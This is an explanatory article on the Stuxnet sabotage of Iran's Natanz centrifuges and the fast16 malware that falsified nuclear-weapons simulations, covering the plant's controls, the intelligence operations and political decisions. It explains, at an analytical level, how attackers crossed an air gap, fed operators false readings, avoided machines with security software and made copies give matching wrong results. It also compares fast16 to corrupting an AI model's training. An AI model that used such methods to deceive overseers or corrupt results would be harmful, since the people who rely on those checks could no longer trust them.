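# Stuxnet: how spying on Iran's enrichment plant became sabotage, and what it means for AI clusters

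## How an enrichment plant works and how it can be damaged

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, between about 2007 and 2010. The New York Times, in 2011 and 2012, attributed it to a United States and Israeli operation code-named Olympic Games. The political scientist Jon Lindsay called it the first computer attack known to have caused physical damage across a border, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and analysts still disagree about how many of them the code broke. People who guard strategic facilities have a more lasting worry about how much Stuxnet's makers knew. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's programme, thought the code's detail about Natanz "must have also unsettled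 the Iranians" (reprinted in Iran Times).

### Enrichment and the cascade

Only 0.72 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for ordinary power reactor fuel, or to about 90 percent for a weapon. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to sort them by weight, using a gaseous uranium compound called uranium hexafluoride.

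A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube, the rotor, that spins very fast about its own axis. The spin presses the gas outward and the heavier molecules crowd the wall a little more than the lighter ones do. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the size of this effect as

α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v² / 2RT]

where M₂ − M₁ is the difference in molecular weight, v the speed of the rotor wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. For uranium hexafluoride the difference is 3 grams per mole. The machines at Natanz had a design wall speed of about 334 metres per second, so at room temperature the formula yields a factor of roughly 1.07. A slow circulation of gas along the length of the tube, which carries the light isotope to the top and the heavy one to the bottom, raises the overall factor to somewhere between 1.2 and 1.5. Since the speed enters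 the formula as a square, designers run rotors as close as they dare to what the metal will bear.

A single centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. The cascade is divided into stages, each made up of centrifuges working in parallel to process more gas. Each stage passes its richer gas forward for further enrichment and its poorer gas back. A cascade at Natanz held 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with fresh gas entering at the tenth, and eighteen cascades made up a module of 2,952 machines. The plant enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent, which is suitable for reactor fuel. But according to Wood and colleagues, an operator who feeds that uranium back into the same machines can start making weapons-grade material within days, which is why a plant that Iran called peaceful alarmed other governments so much.

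### A centrifuge that broke by itself

The IR-1, the centrifuge model at Natanz, is based on a Dutch design that reached Iran through Pakistan. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for Urenco, a British-German-Dutch enrichment company. Pakistan used one of the Dutch designs to build its P1 centrifuge, and from 1987 Khan's network supplied Iran with drawings and parts. Albright and Walrond (2011) point out in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* that the Dutch original already broke too often, and they took the plant's output as a sign that Iran had not fixed the problem.

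Much of the IR-1 centrifuge's fragility comes from its rotor, which consists of four aluminium tubes joined by three flexible steel bellows. A rotor of that length has natural bending frequencies at which a small wobble grows into a large one. The IR-1 runs above some of these frequencies, so every start and stop takes it through speeds that can shake it apart. The rotor also breaks if it spins too fast, because the aluminium fails at a wall speed of around 440 to 450 metres per second.

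The gas brings a second danger. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of it, at near-vacuum pressure, because at higher pressure the gas turns solid on the rotor wall, unbalances the rotor and crashes it. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) estimates that a fivefold rise in pressure would bring an IR-1 close to that point. Even a very small imbalance can destroy a centrifuge. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, recalled that microbes from technicians' hands had ruined early machines during assembly. La Radioactivité's *Technical Challenges* quotes him as saying that a centrifuge that failed in this way "was reduced to powder".

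Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, said up to ten percent of the centrifuges broke each year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2021) gives failure rates "often exceeding 20 percent per year". The higher figure covers all the years the machine was in use, including the bad early ones and possibly some sabotage, which may explain the difference. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009. If all of them had been running, even ten percent a year would have meant more than two failures every day.

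Iran tolerated frequent centrifuge failures. It often ran the rotors below their design speed to reduce the strain on them, and it built centrifuges faster than it lost them. In the summer of 2010 it had about 4,000 in operation and another 5,000 in stock, according to the control-systems analyst Ralph Langner (2013) in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the most detailed public study of the plant's controls. Langner is scathing about the engineers at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010), in *What is Iran’s competence in operating centrifuges?*, were less critical. They estimated that each machine delivered between 45 and 66 percent of Iran's own target, but warned against assuming that the operators were incompetent. Both assessments can be right, because the plant produced enriched uranium steadily while losing machines at a rate that no commercial operator would accept. A saboteur could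 exploit that rate, since a few extra failures among so many might not attract attention.

### From the screen to the valve

To keep production going while centrifuges kept breaking, Iran added equipment that the European original lacked. A crashing centrifuge sends a pulse of hot gas down the pipes that can destroy its neighbours, so each IR-1 at Natanz had a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When the vibration passed a dangerous level, the control system shut the valves within milliseconds and isolated the machine. But if several machines in one stage were cut off before anyone could replace them, the pressure on the remaining ones rose. Iran therefore gave every stage an exhaust valve, which bled off the excess into a dump tank. Langner compares the result to an intensive care unit, and notes that a Urenco cascade of essentially the same design ran without any such valves.

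The cost of the arrangement was dependence. Natanz could not enrich for long without its protection system, and that system ran on computers.

Industrial controllers ran the equipment at Natanz. A controller is a small dedicated computer, usually without a screen or keyboard, that reads sensors and drives valves and motors many times a second. A large model from the German company Siemens handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. A smaller Siemens model set the speed of the 164 motors in a single cascade. Engineers wrote the programs for these controllers on ordinary Windows laptops and loaded them on site.

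The controller sets a rotor's speed by sending a target frequency to a frequency converter, a programmable power supply that feeds the motor current at that frequency. The converter reports the speed back, and the controller's program stores it in memory. The supervisory software in the control room reads the value from that memory, not from the motor, and displays it. If the program stops updating the value, the display keeps showing the last one. This frozen reading can look the same as a live one from a healthy rotor, which turns at constant speed.

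The operator sees only what the controller reports, unless someone has installed an instrument that bypasses the controller. Software alarms have the same limitation because they use the same values. Anyone who can change the controller's program can therefore change both what the machine does and what its operators believe it is doing. This weakness is common in industrial plants. In its 2023 guide to securing such systems, the US standards agency NIST lists interference with protection equipment among the incidents to expect, along with false information sent to operators to disguise unauthorised changes. NIST also notes that plants usually rank integrity and availability above confidentiality, whereas an office that guards secrets would probably put confidentiality first.

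### What crosses an air gap

Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, a separation called an air gap. Lewis (2020) writes that people therefore thought the plant was impenetrable to a cyberattack.

An air gap stops network traffic, but a working plant still has to let in specialists to program and repair its controllers, and they bring their own laptops and memory sticks. Many work for outside contractors, whose security, Langner argues, was much weaker than the plant's. An attacker who infects a contractor's laptop can wait for its owner to carry it past the guards and plug it in. The owner need not be disloyal, or even careless by the standards of the trade. Albright, Brannan and Walrond also thought the attackers might have first targeted the personal computers of Natanz staff.

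Saboteurs can also tamper with spare parts, and Iran was unusually vulnerable to this. It acquired Siemens controllers of the relevant type in 2002 or 2003, after which Siemens stopped selling to it, and it bought frequency converters through smuggling networks, changing suppliers several times. A buyer who has to get parts this way would struggle to complain to the manufacturer or insist on an audit. Before Stuxnet was discovered, a foreign intelligence service had reportedly sabotaged some Turkish converters used at the Natanz pilot plant, though the damage was limited.

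The air gap still leaves the attacker without a live connection, so he can't watch what his code is doing and correct it. The code has to identify its target, choose when to act and measure its effect without his help, so he has to learn what he needs to know about the plant before he sends the code.

### Spying, altering and destroying

Lindsay distinguishes exploitation, the covert theft or use of data, from attack, which degrades the normal working of hardware or software. Austin Long (2017) distinguishes intelligence collection, covert action and military operations, and treats Stuxnet as covert action. Three terms are useful for a plant like Natanz. *Intelligence access* is a foreign service's ability to observe a facility from inside, through a person, a device or a network intrusion. *Sabotage* is deliberate damage to a rival's facility or its output, and here means covert damage unless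 stated otherwise. An *integrity attack* is sabotage that makes data or results wrong while the system appears to work.

An integrity attack doesn't have to break anything. The Institute for Science and International Security worked out what would happen if someone shut off most of the centrifuges in a cascade but left its exits open. The initial disruption might wreck some machines, but the cascade would then settle into making less product at a lower enrichment. An operator with accurate instruments would notice within hours, but one who saw false readings might blame the centrifuges for months.

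Altering a process takes more knowledge than stealing documents. To steal documents, an intelligence service has to find them and get them out. Specialists at home can interpret them, and if the service takes the wrong files, it loses some time. To alter a process, an attacker must know which controller governs which valve, what the normal readings are, and when the protection system will step in and undo the changes. Langner describes three layers that an attacker has to master together: the office-type computers over which the code spreads, the controllers it manipulates, and the physical equipment that breaks.

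Open destruction can require the least knowledge of the plant. A bomber needs to know where the plant is and roughly how deep its halls lie. Even an attacker using code, if they don't mind being discovered, only has to find one physical weakness and exploit it until equipment breaks. Centrifuge rotors were known to be fragile, so Stuxnet's makers needed little research to find that weakness.

An attacker who wants the damage to look like bad luck needs everything that an open attacker needs, and must also know how many machines fail in a normal month and what the engineers will conclude when they take a broken one apart. The attack also has to be tested beforehand. Langner infers that the attackers must have tested their code on a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes of pressure and speed. He estimates that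 well over half of the development cost went into concealment. That is one analyst's guess, and no budget has surfaced to check it against, but the code supports the general point that concealment took a lot of work. It contains two separate routines for wearing out rotors, and the more elaborate one depended on so many details of the plant that a change in the number of centrifuges per cascade would have made it useless.

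Lindsay concludes from this that complexity makes cyber attacks harder than is commonly thought, and favours strong states over weak ones. Langner objects that the attack was expensive because it hit a unique plant in secret, and that an attacker willing to hit many standard power stations openly could reuse the methods for far less money. They disagree about other targets, but agree that the attack on Natanz took a great deal of knowledge and preparation.

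Even the IAEA inspectors who visited the plant regularly lacked some of that knowledge. Iran never let them examine the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers, and it did not declare the make of its frequency converters. Stuxnet checked for particular models of both before it acted. Albright, Brannan and Walrond concluded in December 2010 that, if Natanz was the target, whoever wrote the code had used information that the IAEA did not have.

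## Learning the plant from inside, 2003 to 2007

Spies obtained what the inspectors could not, and if Dutch press reports are right, they started before the public had heard of Natanz. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site in August 2002, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA, made the agency's first visit in February 2003. But Dutch intelligence had broken into Iranian defence email in 2000, and Western services learned of the project that way, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program*, which summarises an investigation by the Dutch daily de Volkskrant. The Dutch had a particular reason to look, because Khan had acquired his knowledge of centrifuges in their country, and their general intelligence service, the AIVD, watched his network closely.

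In 2004 the CIA and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reportedly asked the AIVD to get them access to Natanz. Iran had not yet begun to install centrifuges in the underground halls. A plant under construction has to admit many suppliers and fitters, so this was probably a good time to try.

### Two companies and a beacon

The AIVD set up two companies, each with Iranian employees, a record of completed jobs, references, and contacts in the Iranian government. The first never got in because something about its setup made the Iranians suspicious, a source told de Volkskrant. The second installed peripheral equipment, and an engineer working for the AIVD entered the complex several times posing as one of its technicians. He collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges, and the Americans and Israelis used it to adapt their code.

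The planners also gathered information with software, beginning with a "beacon", a small program that they meant to place in the plant's computers to map how the controllers ran the centrifuges. David Sanger described this work in The New York Times in June 2012, and *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints much of his article as a teaching case in the law of war. Sanger told the Boston broadcaster GBH (2012) that the beacon then "phoned home" to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, and to its Israeli counterpart, Unit 8200. An air gap separated the plant's computers from outside networks, so presumably a person or a laptop carried the results out. The AIVD's engineer could have done it, but none of these reports connects him with the beacon.

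De Volkskrant reported that Germany, Britain and France also helped. Germany supplied technical details of the Siemens systems, but the newspaper could not establish what Britain and France contributed.

### Libya's centrifuges

Besides a map of the controls, the planners needed centrifuges to test whether code could break them. The United States had some from Libya. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, he handed over P1 centrifuges, forerunners of the IR-1, that he had bought from Khan's network. The United States stored them at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee.

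The officials running Olympic Games borrowed some of these machines for what they called "destructive testing". They divided the work among several Energy Department laboratories so that even trusted nuclear staff would not work out its purpose. In Sanger's account, the code entered the test computers, waited for days or weeks, and then changed the centrifuges' speed so abruptly that they self-destructed.

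Reports differ on the size of the test. GBH describes a full-scale replica of Natanz, while Sanger's article describes small-scale tests and a "virtual replica". His account is easier to believe, since a full-scale copy of even one module would have needed nearly 3,000 centrifuges. *Operation "Olympic Games"* (Kamiński, 2020), a study from Poland's War Studies University, adds that Israel probably ran its own tests at its Dimona nuclear site. Langner's inference that the attackers used a working cascade filled with uranium gas has partial support, since Sanger confirms that the tests used real machines but doesn't mention gas or a cascade.

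The dates are also uncertain. The first successful trial seems to have taken place in early 2006, and it led President George W. Bush to approve the operation. Kamiński, who relies on Sanger's book, dates the decision to use the code against Natanz to 2008, at the end of Bush's term. But de Volkskrant reports that the code was already inside the plant by the autumn of 2007. Bush may have approved the work in stages, first the development and later the larger attacks, or one of the dates may be wrong. Sanger's date came from interviews over 18 months with anonymous officials, who could easily have got a year wrong when recalling a secret programme several years later.

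### The Iranian engineer and the Dutch one

Two published accounts of the delivery disagree about who carried the code in.

Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, described an Iranian engineer whom the AIVD had already recruited when the request came in 2004. He posed as a mechanic for the front company, supplied data that helped the code's developers, and around September 2007 went into Natanz with a USB stick. According to SC World's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, their account leaves open whether he put the code into the plant's systems himself or infected the computer of an engineer there, who may not have known. The account rests on four Dutch and foreign intelligence sources. One of them called the Dutch route "the most important way" in, which suggests that there were other routes.

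In January 2024 Huib Modderkolk, the Dutch half of that pair, published a different version in de Volkskrant after two more years of research. He identified the man as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch civil engineer. The AIVD recruited van Sabben in 2005 because he did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). He didn't need an invented career, because he worked for a transport company in Dubai that had sent spare parts to Iran's oil and gas industry. The company said it knew nothing of his other work. In 2007 he brought infected equipment into Natanz and installed it on water pumps, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's summary of the report, *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment*. He died in a motorcycle accident near his home in January 2009, aged 36.

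Modderkolk's second account is far better sourced. He drew on 43 people, including 19 from the AIVD and its military counterpart and some former employees of the CIA, Mossad and Israeli military intelligence. But it is not an independent check on the first account, because he worked on both. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* treats it as a correction of the first, when the reporters believed the agent was Iranian. But the agents differ in more than nationality. The first was already working for the AIVD in 2004 and used a front company and a USB stick, while the second joined in 2005, had a genuine employer and brought in equipment. Perhaps there were two men, and the Iranian did the observing while van Sabben made the delivery, but nobody has published evidence for this.

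The sharpest objection was to the water pump, which Langner told SecurityWeek "cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". A pump itself has nowhere to store a program, but a small controller or a laptop supplied with it could carry one. Asharq Al-Awsat's wording allows for this, since it describes the equipment being put onto the pumps. SC World reported that Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA in 2007, would not confirm the claim to de Volkskrant because the information remains classified. A source also told the newspaper that Hayden had put the cost of developing Stuxnet at one to two billion dollars. The security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted the sum, and Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, found it "hard to take seriously" without an explanation of how it was calculated.

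The damage described in the 2024 account is also hard to square with other evidence. According to that account, a thousand centrifuges failed, and the results appeared eight months after van Sabben fitted the equipment. If he delivered it in autumn 2007, the results would have appeared in mid-2008, which matches Sanger's date for the first failures. But the number doesn't match anything from that year. Sanger calls the first attacks small, and Iran's known loss of about 1,000 machines came in late 2009 or early 2010, when van Sabben had been dead for most of a year. Cyber Daily notes that he apparently installed an earlier version of the code than the one that spread around the world. The account, or the press summaries of it, may have credited his delivery with damage done by later versions.

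Both versions agree that an AIVD agent with technical cover entered Natanz in 2007 and helped get the code in, and this is probably true. His name and what he carried are much less certain.

### What Dutch ministers knew

The 2024 report set off an argument in The Hague about who had approved the mission. According to DutchNews.nl, neither Jan Peter Balkenende's government nor the parliamentary committee that hears secret briefings from the intelligence services knew that a Dutchman had released the virus. But the Dutch trade publication Computable, drawing on the same investigation, reported that it is unclear whether Balkenende knew and that he declined to comment. The AIVD seems to have known only part of the plan. Cyber Daily reports that the service and van Sabben understood that the operation would delay Iran's programme, but did not know what kind of virus would be used.

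This alarmed Wim Voermans, a professor of constitutional law. In remarks published by Leiden University (2024), he said the mission could have put the Netherlands "in direct conflict with Iran", and the committee that oversees the intelligence services had heard nothing about it.

Members of parliament asked the government what had happened, and the interior minister, Hugo de Jonge, answered three sets of questions on 26 January 2024. In the first, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra en Palmen* (2024), he would not say whether political leaders had known of the operation or approved it, only that the services had worked under ministerial responsibility then as they do now. In the second, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller* (2024), he was asked to confirm that the AIVD had knowingly joined a sabotage operation without knowing that its agent would introduce a virus.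 He cited the duty of secrecy and left any inquiry to the independent oversight body. In the third, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2024), he refused to give a timeline of the mission or to say whether anyone had investigated van Sabben's death.

He answered that Dutch law lets the services act to disrupt a threat, though it does not use the word "sabotage", and that the intelligence act of 2002, which was in force during the operation, already provided a basis for this. On that reading, the AIVD did not need a new mandate to go from collecting information at Natanz to interfering with the plant.

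Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, thinks the public was too quick to assume that the AIVD acted alone. If the AIVD did not know what the operation involved, he argues, it could hardly have informed ministers. If its leaders did know, they are very unlikely to have kept it from ministers, because the explanatory notes to the law treat a minister's involvement in such risky decisions as self-evident. He also points out that an active AIVD role is still an assumption. His argument relies on how the system was supposed to work, which is weak evidence of how it did work in 2007. It also overlooks the possibility, described by de Volkskrant's sources, that the AIVD knew the operation's purpose but not its means. In that case, the AIVD could still have told a minister the purpose, and the minister could have asked what the Americans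 and Israelis intended to do.

### Where the code used the knowledge

Analysts found the best evidence of inside knowledge in the code, so it doesn't depend on any of these witnesses. Albright and colleagues, whom Kamiński quotes, concluded in 2012 that intelligence agencies had to penetrate both the plant and the Iranian companies that illicitly obtained Siemens equipment and prepared it for the centrifuge programme. The table lists what the attackers had to know and which features of the code required it. It can be uncertain whether the code used a fact and, separately, how the attackers learned it.

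| What the attackers had to know | Choice that depended on it | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The models of controller and frequency converter | The code checked for particular models and left other equipment alone | The check is documented in the code. The Dutch agent, the beacon and German help are reported sources for the knowledge; no government has confirmed them |
| The layout of a cascade, with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages | The code grouped the machines in the same pattern | Documented: Langner matched the two. How the attackers learned the layout is inferred |
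| The normal speed of the rotor | After changing the speed, the code returned the rotors to 1,064 hertz, the nominal value, as the analysis in D’Ascanio sets out | Documented in the code. The attackers could have learned the figure outside Iran |
| How the control room received its readings | The code recorded normal operation for weeks, then sent normal signals during an attack | The deception is documented. That inside reports guided its design is inferred |
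| Maintenance habits: staff moved files on removable drives | The code spread through such drives | The method is documented. The attackers may have relied on common industrial practice |
| How often machines failed, and what the operators would blame | Short attacks, separated by weeks of normal running | The timing is documented. That the attackers fitted it to the failure rate is inferred, with support from one anonymous official |
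| Which contractors supplied control systems | In 2009 and 2010 the attackers released new versions at five Iranian companies, NL Times reports | The five companies are reported. Why the attackers chose them is inferred |

The attackers could have learned some of this without a person inside the plant. They could have measured the rotor's speed limits on the Libyan centrifuges. Iran often ran its own machines below 1,064 hertz, so this number more likely came from the design than from someone reading a display at Natanz. Siemens and its customers knew how the controllers worked.

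The cascade layout is different, because Iran had arranged its centrifuges in its own way. Langner used photographs from President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 tour of the plant to match the code to this layout. Schneier (2012), in *Another Piece of the Stuxnet Puzzle*, considered the match conclusive proof that the code was made for Natanz. If the code went in during 2007, the people who wrote it did not have those photographs and must have got the layout from the plant or one of its suppliers.

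The last row may also reflect the loss of an agent who could enter the plant. With such an agent, the attackers would not have needed to infect five outside companies and wait. They turned to the contractors in 2009, the year van Sabben died, perhaps because they no longer had anyone to send. If the 2019 account is right and the agent was an Iranian, his access may have ended for reasons nobody has reported.

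### From observing to damaging

According to de Volkskrant, the 2004 request was for access, which can serve either spying or sabotage. Planning for sabotage had certainly begun by 2006. By May 2007 Iran had installed 1,700 centrifuges, and the United States and Israel took this as the signal to act. They provided the virus and told the AIVD that it was time to infiltrate the plant.

Moving from spying to sabotage required little change at Natanz itself. In the 2019 account, the same engineer, under the same cover, first collected information about the controls and later brought in the code that altered them. A guard who admitted him in September 2007 would have seen a technician who had visited before without incident. The guard would not have known that people outside the plant had decided to turn these visits into an attack, and the AIVD may not have fully known either.

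The decision in Washington was President Bush's, and in 2006 he had few good options. European allies were divided over what sanctions would cost them. After the false claims about Iraq's weapons, he had little credibility in accusing another country of seeking a bomb. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks urged him to consider a military strike, according to SecurityWeek's *Author David Sanger Says President Obama Ordered Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. But air strikes looked difficult. Hayden recalled in his memoirs that the plans involved many raids to suppress Iran's air defences before any aircraft attacked the nuclear sites, which were scattered and fortified. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit in the military's Strategic Command, joined intelligence officials in offering Bush an alternative, which he accepted.

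Israel was the other reason. Its leaders believed that Iran was close to a weapon and pressed Washington to bomb. Israel's air force destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, which made its threat to act alone credible. In an estimate dated November of that year, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003. The main findings became public in early December, and Bush felt that they limited his ability to take military action. Early in 2008, according to press reports that Kamiński cites, Israel asked the United States for powerful bunker-busting bombs, refuelling equipment and permission to fly over Iraq. The Americans refused and instead offered Israel a part in an operation to slow Iran's programme. Kamiński argues that the operation's real achievement was to spare the United States a bombing campaign and to discourage Israel from starting one.

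If Mossad was already asking the Dutch for help in 2004, Israel joined before 2008, and the offer must have meant a larger part or a firmer promise. The absence of an Israeli air strike in those years does not prove that the code prevented one, since Israel also had to weigh the same military obstacles and its ally's refusal to help. Hayden wrote that everyone involved knew they could slow Iran's programme but not stop it. The aim of preventing an Israeli strike helps explain why the planners could accept this modest result, since a delay that Israel could see and had helped to cause might be enough to dissuade it from attacking.

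By the time Bush left office, the attacks had caused no wholesale destruction. He met Barack Obama at the White House days before the January 2009 inauguration and urged him to preserve two secret programmes, Olympic Games and the drone campaign in Pakistan. Obama authorised further attacks, and Sanger reports that the new president ordered increasingly sophisticated ones from his first months in office.

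## False results in weapons simulations, from 2005

A second piece of malware, besides Stuxnet, may have targeted Iran's nuclear program. In August 2005, some months before the first successful test of Stuxnet, someone compiled malicious code, now called fast16, that altered the results of engineering simulations. It looked for simulations of a nuclear detonation. SentinelOne, an American security company, published the first public analysis, *fast16*, in April 2026. The most likely target is Iran's work on the weapon itself, rather than the enrichment that Stuxnet attacked.

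Fast16 was an integrity attack whose only damage was false simulation results. Stuxnet used false readings to hide the physical damage it did to centrifuges. A team that designs by simulation uses the results to decide what to try next, so false results may lead it to change a sound design or keep a flawed one. Corrupting the training of an AI model would be the same kind of sabotage.

Damage like this is hard to measure from outside. Inspectors could count the centrifuges that Iran removed from Natanz, but a spoiled calculation leaves no broken equipment for them to count. Recovery is also harder for the victims, because even after they find the code, they have to work out which of their past results they can still trust.

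### From a name on a list to a uranium core

The name fast16 became public nine years before anyone explained it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the NSA. One of them included a list of drivers, or low-level software, that the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had broken into. The hackers could use the list to check whether a driver belonged to a friendly service or was a reason to pull back. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

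That October someone uploaded a copy of the code to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019 but couldn't decipher it for years, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* in Zero Day. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, eventually used AI to work out what it did.

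Fast16 contained 101 rules for recognising and altering the programs it targeted. SentinelOne turned the rules into search patterns and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and the strongest matches came from three products. LS-DYNA is an American program that models crashes and explosions, PKPM is a Chinese package for designing buildings, and MOHID is a Portuguese model of coastal waters. PKPM was a doubtful candidate because every PKPM file that SentinelOne dates was built after fast16. Earlier versions of PKPM might have matched too, or the resemblance might be accidental.

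Four days after SentinelOne's report, the security researcher Ruben Santamarta published *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (Reversemode, 2026). He had worked out how the code changed the numbers but not what the numbers represented. He guessed that they represented the strength of some material, and he published the values in case another reader recognised them. David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, noticed that one of the values matched the ordinary density of solid uranium.

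Albright's institute was by then working with the security company Symantec, whose researchers had earlier analyzed Stuxnet. In May 2026 Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program not on SentinelOne's list. In both programs, fast16 acted only on full simulations of high explosives compressing something as dense as uranium, and not on crash tests or other everyday work. One further set of alterations seems to be for a program that neither Symantec nor Santamarta could identify.

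### The same wrong answer on every machine

An engineer who doubts a result can run the calculation again on another computer. If a faulty chip or a damaged installation caused the error, the second computer will usually give a different result. Fast16 defeated this check by copying itself to other computers on the same local network. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) reports that the second computer then made the same alteration and gave what Guerrero-Saade called "the right wrong answer".

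The engineers could still have caught the false results by repeating a simulation on an unaffected computer. Fast16 would not install itself on a computer that had any of 18 security products, presumably because one of them might have exposed it, so a protected machine on the same network would have calculated correctly. So would a computer with no connection to that network, or one running a version of the simulation software that the attackers had not prepared for. Vikram Thakur, a technical director at Symantec, told Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers. An engineer who blamed his own design would have had little reason to repeat the simulation elsewhere.

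### Following the engineers' software

Symantec sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each written by the attackers for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Alterations this precise worked only on the exact build they targeted, so the attackers had more work whenever the engineers installed a new version.

The attackers also seem to have added support for at least one older version after a newer one, if the groups are in the order they were written. The Symantec researchers think that the engineers may have blamed the software for their strange results and gone back to an earlier release, and that the attackers then added support for it. Somebody would have had to report the change, which would mean that the attackers kept their intelligence access after the sabotage began and used it to keep the sabotage working.

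This reading is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and Symantec calls it anecdotal. Researchers have found only one copy of fast16, so they infer the history from the order of rules in a single file. The attackers might have obtained the versions out of order, or learned from one inventory that different engineers used different releases. Or they might have covered every version they could get because they didn't know which one the engineers ran. But the size of the alteration differs between builds, and Symantec suggests that the attackers adjusted it to the simulations the engineers were running at the time. Attackers who were guessing at versions would have had less reason to do that.

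The dates fit a long operation. The component that holds the rules was ready in July 2005, so if the attackers followed the engineers through several releases, they must have started well before then. The institute calls it a "multi-year sustained operation" in its analysis, which Homeland Security Newswire reprinted in part as *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*.

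The attackers had to know which kind of simulation mattered to a weapons team and how far they could alter the result before it looked absurd, which was harder than knowing the software version. In Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* (June 2026), Santamarta argues that the tampering began under conditions for which little data has been published. Without decades of its own weapons research to show what a correct result looked like under those conditions, a team trying to catch up would have had to trust the program.

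### What the engineers would have seen

Analysts disagree about what the false results were meant to make the engineers believe. In Zero Day's account, fast16 understated the pressure in the uranium when a simulated detonation was close to succeeding, so a workable design appeared to fail. Albright thinks the engineers would have changed their calculations or added explosive and failed again, losing time and morale and perhaps quarrelling among themselves. He doubts that the false numbers were ever used in a real device. Before anyone had identified the target, SentinelOne suggested that such errors could contribute to catastrophic damage.

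Symantec is less certain that the aim was to fake a failure. It says the engineers may have seen a false failure, a false success or results that made no sense. When its researchers tested the tampered LS-DYNA, the simulated uranium compressed more than it should have, which seems to be the opposite of what Zero Day describes.

Both effects can occur in the same run. A simulation of this kind advances in tiny steps, each starting from the results of the one before. If the program understates the pressure in the metal, the metal compresses too easily in the next step. An engineer who looked at the pressure might therefore see a failure, while a colleague who looked at the compression might see a success. If they compared their results, they might realise that the values were inconsistent. Symantec similarly says that the output might satisfy a layman, but an expert could notice that related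 values no longer agreed. Albright thinks that a reduction of a few percent would not have looked unusual.

Even if the engineers noticed the false results, the sabotage could still have worked, because they would have lost time looking for a mistake in their physics or reinstalling old software. The order of the rules may suggest that they did reinstall it.

### Who wrote it, and for whom

Nobody has admitted to writing fast16. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment to Fountain, and the Israeli military did not reply.

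The best evidence for an American or allied author is the leaked list. The NSA recognised fast16 and told its hackers not to worry about it, as one would expect if the agency or a friendly service had made it, but the entry does not identify the author. SentinelOne adds that the code contains traces of programming habits from the 1970s and 1980s, which it associates with engineers from government or military work. Several countries had such engineers. Other governments could also study LS-DYNA, which began at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, but had been on commercial sale since the 1980s. Together, the list and the specialised knowledge of weapons make the United States or a close ally the probable author, though the evidence doesn't show which.

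The list also suggests that someone used the code, since the NSA would have little reason to warn its hackers about a program they could never encounter. But the dates in the files only show when its makers compiled them. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* dates an attack to 2005, while Zero Day more cautiously says the release date is unknown.

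The claim that Iran was the target is also an inference. Zero Day describes nuclear experts as "certain" of it, but Albright, whom it quotes in support, says he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. He favours Iran because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. The headline on his institute's analysis calls Iran a "credible target", which describes the evidence better than "certain" does.

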